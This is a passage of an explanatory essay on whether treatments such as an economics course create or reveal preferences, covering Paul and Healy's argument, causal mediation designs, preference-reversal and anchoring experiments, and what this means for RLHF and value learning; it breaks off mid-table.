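# Preference creation and preference revelation: treatments that change what people want, and the problem they pose for value learning

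## What it means to create or reveal a preference

Preference creation and preference revelation are two explanations for why a person comes out of an experience wanting something they did not seem to want before. The experience can be a course, a drug, the birth of a child or a few months with an AI assistant. It may have given the person a new preference, or it may have revealed one they already had.

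*Transformative Treatments*, by Paul and Healy, uses the example of an introductory economics course. Suppose that when a student starts the course in September, she splits bills evenly, lends out her notes and gives to most people who ask. By December she keeps more for herself, and she says she likes it better that way.

On one account, the course made her selfish. She had no particular wish to come out ahead of her friends until a term of problem sets about people who maximise their own payoff gave her one. On the other account, she had always wanted to look after her own interests more than she did, but confusion stopped her. She had never worked out what she gave up by being generous, or she felt she had no right to take it into account, and the course cleared this up. In both accounts, her friends see the same student in December and hear the same explanation from her. The accounts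 differ only about what she wanted in September. That difference matters because, as Paul and Healy point out, people think very differently of a class that indoctrinates its students and one that helps them express views of their own.

### Preferences, choices and treatments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a "subjective comparative evaluation", meaning that a person prefers X to Y when that person considers X better. Liking coffee is a preference only if it means liking coffee more than something else, such as tea. A choice, by contrast, is an action, such as picking up the coffee.

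Not everyone distinguishes creating a preference from revealing one. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, and some economists still read their theory that way. On that reading, the economics student chose one way in September and another in December, so her preferences changed. The distinction between creating and revealing only matters if preferences are states of mind that can exist without showing in behaviour. There are decent grounds for thinking they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize they win in a lottery, and that a choice as complicated as what to study depends on beliefs about where each course leads as well as on what the person wants.

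Some preferences also rest on others. A person who learns that fluoride prevents cavities may start to prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may drop the preference if she stops believing it. Her preference for the toothpaste is new, but she wanted healthy teeth all along. An underlying preference is what a person wants because of their lasting character and values, as distinct from what they say or choose on one occasion. Paul and Healy use a strict standard. They mean the core of someone's character, the part whose replacement would lead other people to say that the person's defining values were gone. A change in how someone rates a snack falls far short of that standard.

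Researchers use "treatment", a term from medicine, for any event or intervention whose effect on people they want to study. In the simplest experiment, they randomly pick some people from a pool to get the treatment, leave the rest alone as a control group, and later measure everyone. The average treatment effect is the average outcome among the treated minus the average outcome in the control group.

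In an invented example, two hundred students each get $10 to divide with a stranger. The hundred who took economics keep $7 on average and the hundred who did not keep $6, so the average treatment effect is $1. Researchers can't observe the same student both taking the course and not taking it, so they compare group averages, using the control group to estimate what the treated students would have done without the course. The $1 average could come from every treated student keeping one dollar more, or from twenty keeping five dollars more and the other eighty not changing.

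### Creating, replacing and revealing

Preference creation happens when a treatment gives a person a preference they did not have before. Sometimes the new preference replaces an older one. If the economics student used to want her friends to do as well as she did, and now wants to do better than them, the course replaced her old preference. Paul and Healy reserve the term "transformative treatment" for events that create or replace underlying preferences. Their candidates include having a child, intense military combat and sudden religious conversion.

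But creation can also fill a gap and displace nothing. Most people have no settled view on most comparisons, and they get by fine. Someone who has to pick one of five objects, and knows which she likes best, never needs to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts such gaps by how they can close. In some cases a complete ranking already lies behind the apparent gap, and the person can find it by reflection or observation. In other cases the gap could close in several ways and nothing about the person settles which. (There are also gaps that never close. The entry's example is someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.)

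A man tries sailing for a weekend and finds he prefers it to golf. If his tastes already determined that he would prefer sailing, the weekend revealed that preference to him. If his tastes didn't determine which he would prefer, the weekend created a preference where he had none, and he lost nothing he used to care about. His friends would describe both cases in the same words.

A treatment reveals a preference when it brings out one the person already had, for example by removing what held it back. In the second story about the economics student, the course removed the muddle that had blocked her wish to look after herself.

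There are good reasons to believe that underlying preferences sometimes change, although the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising are all consistent with stable tastes and changes only in prices and incomes. If that were always true, every treatment would work by changing people's circumstances or their information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is sceptical and lists evidence against this view. Eating and sexual behaviour vary with blood sugar and hormones, and adults remember wanting quite different things as children. It is also hard to make sense of refining one's taste, or of restraining oneself now to become a different sort of person later, if tastes never change. This evidence does not show whether a particular student's preferences changed in a particular course.

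### Two meanings of "reveal"

The word "reveal" has two meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In economics, a choice reveals a preference by informing an observer. In the simplest version, if a person picks X when Y was also available, the observer infers that X is at least as good as Y for that person. The preference was already active and produced the choice, so only the observer's knowledge has changed.

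A treatment reveals a preference when it removes something in the person, such as shyness, fear or confusion, that kept them from acting on a preference they already had. Their behavior changes, but the underlying preference stays the same. As a side effect, an observer may also learn what the person prefers.

An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to make a point about consistency in choice also shows how the meanings differ. Erna, a dinner guest, can have the last piece of fruit in the basket, an apple, or nothing for dessert. She has nothing because she is polite. A host who applies the economists' rule to this choice concludes that Erna likes going without at least as much as she likes apples, and the host is wrong about her appetite. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple, because taking it would no longer have been impolite. In effect,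 the orange is a treatment that unblocks Erna's liking for apples, and the host can learn about that liking from her choice only after the unblocking.

So a blocked preference makes the choices before the treatment misleading, and an observer who takes them at face value will think that the treatment created the preference. Evidence for one kind of revealing also does not carry over to the other. If a study finds that what people pick on Monday predicts what they pick on Friday, that supports the idea that choices inform observers, but it leaves open whether a course or a drug that changed people's choices uncovered a preference they already had. Both meanings also assume that there was a preference to find, whereas *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is one of many works to hold that people construct preferences during an interaction.

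### How AI systems learn what people want

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. Most methods estimate a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what a person does, assumes that the person is roughly maximising some reward over time, with some mistakes, and searches for the reward function that best explains the actions. In the most common version, the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility, so people usually choose the better option and occasionally choose a worse one (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

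Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to fine-tune large language models, starts from comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those verdicts. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in expanded form is:

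P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for A predicts that the person picks A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

Both methods usually assume a fixed preference behind the data. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the date or on what has happened to the rater since the last comparison. If a rater picks A over B ten times in spring, takes a course, and picks B over A ten times in autumn, the best-fitting scores for A and B are equal, as they would be for a rater who was always indifferent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the same assumption of stability in direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

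Researchers often treat preferences collected this way as if they were people's values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, audited 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how they treat values. Of these papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and only 9% based values on principles.

The 82% figure probably overstates how much of alignment research as a whole uses preferences, because of how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. They started from four influential papers, most of them about human feedback, gathered 576 later papers that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Papers that cite the founding work on preference training will tend to use preferences. The figure seems reliable for the human-feedback tradition, since the annotators agreed with each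 other on that question about 86% of the time. The finding that 53% of the papers treat values as static is much less reliable, because the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. The formulas themselves are better evidence that these methods assume a fixed preference.

A treatment can produce the same change in what people choose and say by revealing a preference they already had or by creating a new one. Paul and Healy argue that we cannot tell which happened, even from a well-run experiment. Anyone judging whether the treatment left people better off may need this information, as may any AI system that learns from their choices and feedback.

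## Why an experiment cannot tell creation from revelation

Paul and Healy, a philosopher and a sociologist, published their argument in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2018. It begins with a limit on what even the best-run experiment can measure.

### What randomization can measure

Ideally, a researcher would compare two worlds that are identical until someone applies the treatment in one of them. Any later difference between the worlds would come from the treatment. The researcher could then look at the same student in both worlds and see what the course did to her.

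Nobody can observe the same student both with and without the course. This is the fundamental identification problem. To identify a quantity is to show that enough data of the right kind would determine it. A larger sample or a better questionnaire won't solve this problem.

Researchers get around the problem by comparing group averages. If a coin flip decides who takes the course, two large groups will be similar in September, so comparing them in December is fair. The coin flip also avoids a weakness in some of the real research on economics students, which observes students who chose their own courses. In those studies, economics may simply attract selfish people.

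Researchers often need only the average treatment effect, but Paul and Healy are interested in cases where researchers also want to know how the treatment produced the outcome.

### Vampires and economists

In their first, deliberately silly thought experiment, vampires have begun to populate North America, and psychologists recruit undergraduates for a randomized study. The students answer questions about vampires and about becoming one, and only a small minority like the idea. A vampire then bites the students in the treatment group. When the psychologists check again later, the control group's answers haven't changed. The bitten students all report richer lives, new sensory pleasures and a new sense of meaning, and none of them wants to be human again.

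If undergraduates are bitten by a vampire and then like being vampires, the better conclusion is that the bite gave them this preference, not that they had wanted to be vampires all along without realising it. The bite would have had the same effect on anyone, whatever they wanted before.

But the reader knows that the preferences were replaced only because she knows about vampires. Paul and Healy raise this objection themselves and accept that the replacement is part of the story they made up. The psychologists in the story have only two sets of questionnaires, and the answers fit a hidden longing just as well as a new preference. Real researchers are usually in the same position, since they run the experiment to find out what the treatment does.

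The second thought experiment has the same structure, with an economics professor in place of the vampire. Psychologists test undergraduates for selfishness and altruism, randomly assign half of them to introductory economics, and test everyone again. The controls have not changed. A very large number of the students who took the course have become more selfish, and in exit interviews many describe their old lives as full of irrational and poorly thought-out decisions. A university could run this trial, and the reader cannot rely on folklore to know what the treatment does.

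### Two routes to the same result

The course might create a selfish preference directly, as the bite produces a taste for being a vampire, or it might reveal an existing one by removing the confusion or guilt that kept it from showing. Philosophers of causation call the second case double prevention, because the course prevents something that was preventing the preference from showing.

A person can close an ordinary door by pushing it, or a spring-loaded door by kicking away the wedge that holds it open. The push produces the movement, while removing the wedge only lets the spring close the door. Either door would have stayed open if the person had done nothing, so an experimenter who records only whether someone intervened and whether the door closed will get the same results from both, however many times she repeats the experiment.

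The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose that researchers measure selfishness on a scale from 0 to 10, and that what a student expresses is her underlying selfishness minus her inhibition:

expressed = underlying − inhibition

In story A, every student's underlying selfishness is 7 throughout, and the course removes an inhibition of 4. In story B, the students have no inhibition, and the course raises their underlying selfishness from 3 to 7.

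| | Before the course | After the course | Controls at the end | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A (revelation) | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Story B (creation) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 3 | 4 |

The change in the selfishness students express equals the change in their underlying selfishness minus the change in their inhibition. The trial shows that expressed selfishness rose by 4, but not how much of that rise came from each source. Both may also have changed, with underlying selfishness rising from 5 to 7 and inhibition falling from 2 to 0.

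When readers questioned the argument online, Paul replied that the deep issue was what the philosophers C. B. Martin and David Lewis called "finkishness". The standard example is a dead wire with a device attached that switches on the current whenever a conductor touches the wire. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but until then the wire is dead. Similarly, a student in story B would act selfishly if she took economics, but in September she has no selfish preference that the course could reveal.

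A large effect is evidence that the course does something, but it can't favour story A over story B, because both predict it. Paul and Healy warn that researchers who already believe in one mechanism will be tempted to read the result as support for it. For example, anyone who accepts Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are stable has ruled out story B before the trial begins.

### Sorting the students, or asking them

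Sorting students by how selfish they were at the start does not separate those in story A from those in story B. Researchers could test everyone, put them into low, middle and high bands, and randomize separately within each band. This might show, for instance, that the course affects only students of middling selfishness. But the test measures expressed selfishness, and students from both stories score 3, so they land in the same band. If the band contains fifty of each, researchers will find an effect of 4, which is correct for all hundred students, but they will not be able to tell from this result that the band contains two kinds of student.

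Paul and Healy say that researchers would need some way of "treating on P", where P is a student's capacity to have her preferences revealed by the course rather than created by it. An experimenter who could do this would randomly decide in which students the course will reveal a preference and in which it will create one, and would then teach them all. Nobody knows how to do that, and it seems like more than the problem requires. An experimenter who could measure a student's underlying selfishness in September would know whether the course revealed or created her preference, without controlling anything about her.

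Asking the students may not settle whether the course changed their preferences or revealed them. In the thought experiment, some say that the course changed the kind of person they are, and others say it helped them see their decisions in a new way. Both groups could be wrong. The students who feel more rational may have absorbed a doctrine so thoroughly that they no longer recognize it as one. Those who claim a transformation may just be better informed and unwilling to admit how foolish they used to be. Paul and Healy also point out that a student may have reconciled herself to a change she can't undo, or be protecting herself from regret, and may not be able to tell that she is doing either.

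Asking students also brings back the problem that randomization was supposed to avoid. To say what the course did to her, a student has to compare herself with the person she would have been without it, whom she has never observed. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*, raise a related concern about surveys that ask respondents what they were assuming when they answered. Asking this "breaks" the experiment, because the researchers never randomized those assumptions. Similarly, students who say "it revealed who I am" may differ from their classmates in many ways unrelated to the course.

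Paul and Healy think that if many subjects say an experience made them into someone new, researchers should take seriously the possibility that it replaced their preferences. But in their view, such testimony can't rule out that the experience revealed preferences the subjects already had.

This argument works best against testimony that people give afterwards. If a student wrote in her diary in September that she hated lending out her notes and did it only because she felt she had to, that entry would favour story A for her, since the course could not have altered it. We would learn much less from an empty diary, because a student who is confused about what she wants may have nothing to write down.

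### Does the control group still match?

Paul and Healy see a second problem, which arises only if the treatment replaced people's underlying preferences. If a research assistant led the treatment group into a room, pushed them out through a side door and brought in different people to answer the final questionnaire, the comparison with the control group would be worthless. A transformative treatment, they argue, similarly replaces people's psychological selves. Random assignment matched the control group to the treated students as they were before the treatment, and those selves no longer exist to answer the questionnaire.

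Paul and Healy's paper seems to have drawn few replies in print. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, lists four works on transformative experience that Paul wrote alone, but not this one. The most useful objections came in 2016, in the comments under a post about the paper by the statistician Andrew Gelman. A commenter who signed as "jrc" accepted that the data fit two mechanisms but saw no second problem. However much the treatment changed people, jrc argued, the control group still shows what the treated group would have been like without it. jrc added that everyone in both groups changes somewhat between the first test and the last.

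jrc is right about the average treatment effect. In the example above, the course raises expressed selfishness by 4 points in both stories, and the controls' score of 3 is the correct comparison in both. The side-door case is different because the newcomers' answers don't result from anything that happened to the original subjects, whereas the bitten students' answers result from the bite. In other work, Paul describes someone who goes through a war or has a first child as the same person with a new self that replaces the old one. The coin assigned persons to groups, and on this view the same persons are still there at the end.

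The second problem does cast doubt on a different inference, from higher ratings to better lives. If the bitten students rate their lives at 9 out of 10 and the controls rate theirs at 6, the bite raised ratings by 3 points. But to conclude that it made the students' lives 3 points better, a researcher has to assume that vampires and humans rate their lives by the same standard, and the bite may have replaced that standard. This is one reason Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, hold that asking whether people are better off "as judged by themselves" gives no determinate answer for certain decisions.

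### Adding a second probe

Underdetermination is harder to dismiss, but it is more limited than it looks. Stories A and B make the same predictions about what a student will do if she takes the course and if she doesn't, but they differ on what she would do in September if something lifted her inhibition and did nothing else.

Suppose that the inhibition in story A is entirely a fear of what other people will think. Before the course starts, researchers have a separate random group of students divide money in complete anonymity. In story A, anonymity removes the inhibition and the students score 7. In story B, there is no inhibition to remove, so they score 3. A trial with this extra group could therefore separate the two stories, which the original trial can't do, so the underdetermination depends on the design of the experiment. Paul and Healy allow for this, since they say only that researchers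 have no suitable means at present, and they end by calling for new methods.

The economists Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin ran an experiment of this kind on a different subject in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told a random half that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 election and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. Both statements were true. Then they offered each participant an extra dollar for authorising a donation, at no cost to the participant, to an organization that strongly opposes immigration. They promised anonymity to half of each group and worded the offer to the other half to suggest that a website for local participants would show who had donated.

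| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

A researcher with only the public column would see the donation rate rise from 20% to 33% but couldn't tell why. The news about Trump might have made people more hostile to immigration, or made hostile people more willing to show it. The private column favours the second explanation. When participants expected anonymity, the donation rate was about 30% whichever news they had heard. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the news made already xenophobic participants more comfortable expressing their views, rather than making participants more xenophobic.

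This is good evidence that a second probe can separate expression from private choice, but weaker evidence about what people actually want. The private rates are averages, so they would look the same if the news had won over some people and put off an equal number. And anonymity removes only the fear of other people's judgement. Bursztyn and colleagues mention in a footnote that concern for self-image can shape private behaviour too. Somebody who would be ashamed of herself for donating might refuse even if nobody could find out.

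Anonymity wouldn't clear up the economics student's confusion or guilt. Even if the course only reveals her selfishness, she would still score 3 on the anonymous test, so a researcher who trusted the test would wrongly conclude that the course created her selfishness.

The probe can also mislead in the other direction. Anonymity might make the exercise feel like a game or give students a new idea, so a score of 7 could come from an underlying 3 plus 4 points added by the probe. A low score supports creation only if the probe removes whatever is holding the student back, and a high score supports revelation only if the probe does nothing else. The probe's results can't establish that it only removes obstacles, so this remains an assumption about causes.

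### What causal mediation analysis adds

Another commenter on Gelman's blog, "Z", wished that Paul and Healy had named the exact quantity that the data do not identify. A good candidate from causal mediation analysis is the split of the course's effect into indirect and direct effects. The indirect effect runs through a mediator, which is something that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The direct effect is everything the treatment does by other routes. If inhibition is the mediator, the indirect effect is revelation and the direct effect includes creation. In story A the indirect effect is 4 and the direct effect is 0, and in story B the values are reversed.

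Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, explain that randomizing the treatment alone identifies neither part. They also show that when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so without further assumptions the trial can't even show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. This holds even though the researchers in their setup measure the mediator for every subject. The economics trial is in a worse position because nobody has a way to measure inhibition. The problem is considerably harder when nobody can observe the mediator separately from the behaviour it affects, so an anonymous commenter's objection that everyone knows randomized trials don't reveal mechanisms is fair only as a general point.

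Imai and colleagues propose several designs that do better. In the parallel design, researchers split the sample in two, randomizing only the treatment in one half and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. For the economics course, the second half would contain taught and untaught students, with and without their inhibitions. The design depends on their consistency assumption, that a student with a given level of inhibition behaves the same way whether she reached that level by herself or the experimenter set it. This is the formal counterpart of "the probe only unblocks". Without it, they write, the second half "provides no information about causal mechanisms".

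Even with consistency, the parallel design gives an exact answer only if lifting the inhibition has the same effect on each student whether or not she has taken the course. The equation in the example above meets this condition because it just subtracts one number from another. Real people may not meet it, and it isn't enough for the condition to hold on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population with two equally common types of people in which the condition holds on average but fails for every individual. In that population, the method estimates an indirect effect of 0, while the true value is 1.

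They also discuss an experiment that came close to switching off an inhibition on selfishness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Many people reject unfair offers even though accepting would earn them money. In 2006 Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the prefrontal cortex while people decided. They reasoned that if people then accepted more unfair offers, that region must normally hold selfish impulses in check.

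The participants all wore the same apparatus and didn't know whether they were receiving real stimulation, which makes the consistency assumption more believable, although researchers can't aim the pulses very precisely. The other condition, that lifting the inhibition has the same effect with or without the treatment, looks false here, because stimulation changed responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones.

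A crossover design would put the same person through both conditions in turn, holding the mediator in the second at the value it had in the first. This works only if the first condition doesn't affect the outcome of the second. That assumption might be reasonable for two rounds of a game, but not for treatments that can't be undone, such as a student taking a course or being bitten and ceasing to be human.

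### Splitting the treatment

Some statisticians would rather split the treatment into its components than manipulate the mediator. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, use the example of nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Then the heart attack rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes shows how much harm smoking does other than by raising blood pressure. Researchers don't have to set anyone's blood pressure, and once such cigarettes are on sale, they can check the answer in an ordinary randomized trial.

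A university could try this with the economics course. One randomly assigned group would get only the lessons that clear up confusion, such as exercises on what you actually lose by lending out your notes. Another would get the full course, including the problem sets about people who maximise their own payoff. If the lessons alone moved students from 3 to 7, that would favour revelation. If they left students at 3 and the full course moved them to 7, that would favour creation.

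The design works only if the lessons don't change what students fundamentally want and the problem sets don't clear up confusion. Both conditions are doubtful. An hour of calculating the cost of generosity may also teach students that cost is what matters. Robins and colleagues require components that someone could actually administer separately, since anyone can divide a treatment in two by inventing labels. The economics lessons meet this requirement. Splitting the course replaces a vague assumption about inhibition with a more specific one about particular lessons, which critics can inspect and further trials can test.

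*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) shows that this method no longer isolates the effect through the mediator when the treatment also changes a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, an economics course brings new friends, who might make a student less embarrassed about self-interest and also give her a taste for it.

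Some treatments can't be divided in a way that isolates a mediator's effect. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery, with walking speed as the mediator. The quality of the artificial knee and the surgeon's skill are clearly separate components, but both are likely to affect how fast the patient walks, so it is hard to think of a realistic change to the surgery that would isolate the effect of walking speed.

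Parenthood looks more like knee surgery than smoking. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion on Gelman's blog, Paul says that having nieces or babysitting doesn't make having a first child any less transformative, because the transformative part is forming the attachment between parent and child. She says this attachment brings a distinctive change in preferences and depends partly on the particular child. If she is right, letting people look after somebody else's children to see whether they discover a wish for their own would not test that change.

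This is her view of how parenthood works, not an experimental result. If she is right, babysitting leaves out what matters. A babysitter who feels no pull towards parenthood might have a preference that only her own child could reveal, or she might have no such preference until the child creates one. A training exercise can likewise reproduce the noise and exhaustion of combat but not the killing. If killing is what changes soldiers, the exercise won't show whether killing created their later preferences or revealed them.

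## Experiments on whether asking produces the preference

A treatment can only reveal a preference that already exists. Story A depends on the assumption that the economics student has an underlying selfishness of 7 before the course begins. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have been testing whether people have such a preference before anyone asks them about it.

### What "already there" can mean

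On the most demanding reading, a person already has a preference only if she has a ranking stored in memory and looks it up when she has to choose. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Maryanne, who has been a vegetarian for years and won't order steak instead of stuffed squash. When she chooses among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes at a Chinese restaurant, though, she may make up her ranking on the spot, and she might have made up a different one in other company or with a menu in a different font. If only stored rankings count, Maryanne already preferred squash to steak but created her preference among the new dishes at the table, and people create preferences like this often.

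A looser reading treats a preference as a disposition. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and Maryanne may likewise prefer one of the new dishes if she would pick it when offered the choice. But a test can change the disposition it is meant to detect. In his 1997 paper on finkish dispositions, David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anything struck it. The glass is fragile but would not break if struck. The dead wire from the previous section is the opposite case, because testing it makes it live.

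Lewis's repair was to hold fixed the inner property a thing has before the test, and ask whether that property and the test together would produce the response. The glass passes and the dead wire fails. For people, a treatment reveals a preference if it lets an unchanged inner property act, and creates one if it works by changing that property. This fits Paul's worry about the economics course, and it seems to me the best reading for her problem. It also shows why asking is risky. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a customer which of two mustards she prefers, and she forms a view because he asked. It was true beforehand that she would pick the French one if asked, but it doesn't follow that she already preferred it.

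On the third reading, a person's existing preference is the one she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned well. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find this idea in Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's work on policy. Sunstein and Thaler count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this reading, a treatment creates a preference only if a fully informed version of the person would not have it. The economics course could therefore give a generous student a new taste for money and still count as revealing her preference, provided she would have wanted more money if she had been better informed. That is an odd description of what happened to her, though it might be a sensible way to judge whether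 the change was good.

### Discovery, construction and query theory

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people first respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but that practice, feedback and real incentives help them find out what they want, and their choices become consistent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that the hypothesis attributes a latent rationality to people whose behaviour doesn't fit the theory.

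The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic took the opposite view, that people construct many preferences while answering. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Slovic holds that people build preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time because they have no complete ordering to reveal.

Both sides can explain why experienced people give consistent answers, but they disagree about what the answers become consistent with. If Plott is right, each person's answers should converge on something particular to that person, however the question is asked. If Slovic is right, the answers should depend on how the question is asked, and practice may only make people consistent with their own earlier answers.

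Query theory, one proposal for how people construct preferences, began as an explanation of a gap that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found in 1990 in how people valued coffee mugs. According to Infante and colleagues, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The usual explanation is that losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one.

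Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan suggested in 2007 that sellers think first of reasons to own the object, while buyers think first of reasons not to. On their account, people ask themselves one question at a time, such as "why would I want this?" and then "why wouldn't I?". They think of more answers to the first question, partly because recalling those answers makes it harder to recall answers to the second.

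To test this, researchers have people list their thoughts as they set a price. They then score the order from 1 (every thought that raises the object's value comes first) to −1 (every such thought comes last). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the experimenters told people to consider the questions in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared, which is good evidence that order matters. But the theory's claim that buyers start with the negatives looks too simple, because the buyers' score is above zero. They also tended to begin with reasons for owning the object, though less strongly than sellers.

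If query theory is roughly right, the reasons were in memory before anyone asked, and the price wasn't.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The experiment that did most to make psychologists doubt that people have stored preferences uses two bets. One offers a high chance of a moderate prize, such as an 80% chance of $10, and the other offers a low chance of a large prize, such as a 20% chance of $45. Subjects choose between the bets and separately state the sure amount of money each bet is worth to them. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Plott and David Grether brought these preference reversals to economists' attention in 1979.

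If people read both answers off one ranking, this should happen only when they make errors. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that such errors can produce much of the pattern. They assume that someone with a stable preference favours the same bet more than half the time in both tasks, although she may be more erratic in one.

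In an extreme hypothetical case, 60 out of 100 people prefer the safer of two bets. They always choose it, but because they find pricing hard, they price it higher only 51% of the time. The other 40 prefer the riskier bet and always price it higher, but they choose it only 51% of the time. About 80 people will then choose the safer bet and only about 31 will price it higher, though nobody's preference has changed.

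O'Donoghue and colleagues reexamined 323 earlier experiments and another 424 from two recent papers that collected choices and valuations from the same people. In 70–80% of them, subjects looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, as the older literature predicts. But even under the researchers' strictest assumptions about error, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second were statistically distinguishable from what stable preferences allow.

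These tests give only limited support for stable preferences, because they compare just two percentages per experiment and can't detect much. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used each person's own choices and valuations, and assumed that both tastes and errors follow a normal distribution, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Whether choosing or pricing made people more cautious depended on the options. Choosing did when a sure amount was compared with a two-outcome lottery, pricing did when a sure amount was compared with a three-outcome lottery, and neither did consistently when both options were two-outcome lotteries. The rejections could be due to the normality assumption instead of unstable preferences, as they acknowledge. Still, I think the classic reversal is weak evidence that people have no preferences between bets, and fairly good evidence that the way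 researchers ask affects the answers by more than random error.

Preference reversals may arise partly because subjects are asked to answer in money. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced the classic reversal, in which people choose safer lotteries but give riskier ones higher values when they value each lottery by naming an equally good sure amount. The reversal disappeared when subjects instead named an equally good probability of winning a prize. Switching from money to units of time had the same effect for delayed payments. This suggests that people can have a usable preference between two lotteries and still be bad at translating it into dollars. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed could reply that agreeing with people's choices doesn't make a method more accurate.

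Plott's hypothesis predicts that practice will reduce preference reversals, and to some extent it does. James Cox and David Grether reported in 1996 that reversals largely faded over repeated rounds of an auction in which bidders saw the results. In 2009 Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer also found that market experience made the usual reversals rarer, but that reversals in the opposite direction appeared.

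Even if the inconsistencies disappeared completely, we wouldn't know what people had learned. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (2016), Andrea Isoni and colleagues found that market experience shapes how people value lotteries, and Fabio Tufano had earlier found the same for drinking an unpleasant liquid. If traders become consistent by moving towards other people's prices, they haven't discovered their own preferences.

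### Arbitrary prices that stay in order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether a meaningless number could set how much a person would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, a student first said whether she would buy it for the last two digits of her social security number in dollars, and then stated the most she would pay. The students knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase.

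Students whose social security numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest. The students didn't know how much the products were worth to them, but they did know which they liked more. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the vast majority valued the better-rated wine above the other.

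Ariely and colleagues' explanation is that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one, and her social security number ends in 25. Nothing about her settles whether to buy the average bottle for $25, but she has to answer, so she says yes. Now she must value the rare bottle at more than $25 as well. Her first answer was arbitrary and the later ones follow from it. Ariely and colleagues call this "imprinting". (Whether choosing something also makes people like it more is a separate question.)

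People often know roughly what wine and keyboards cost in shops, so a second experiment used something with no market price. The researchers played 132 people, mostly MIT students, a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked another the same about 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question. Then, in each of nine rounds, everyone stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A random draw after each round determined whether they heard the sound and were paid.

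Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated this experiment with 116 students in Bologna and reported the results in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer* (2014). The average payments that people demanded were:

| Amount in the first question | Ariely and colleagues, US cents | Maniadis and colleagues, euro cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 39.82 | 19.60 |
| No question | 43.87 | 22.76 |
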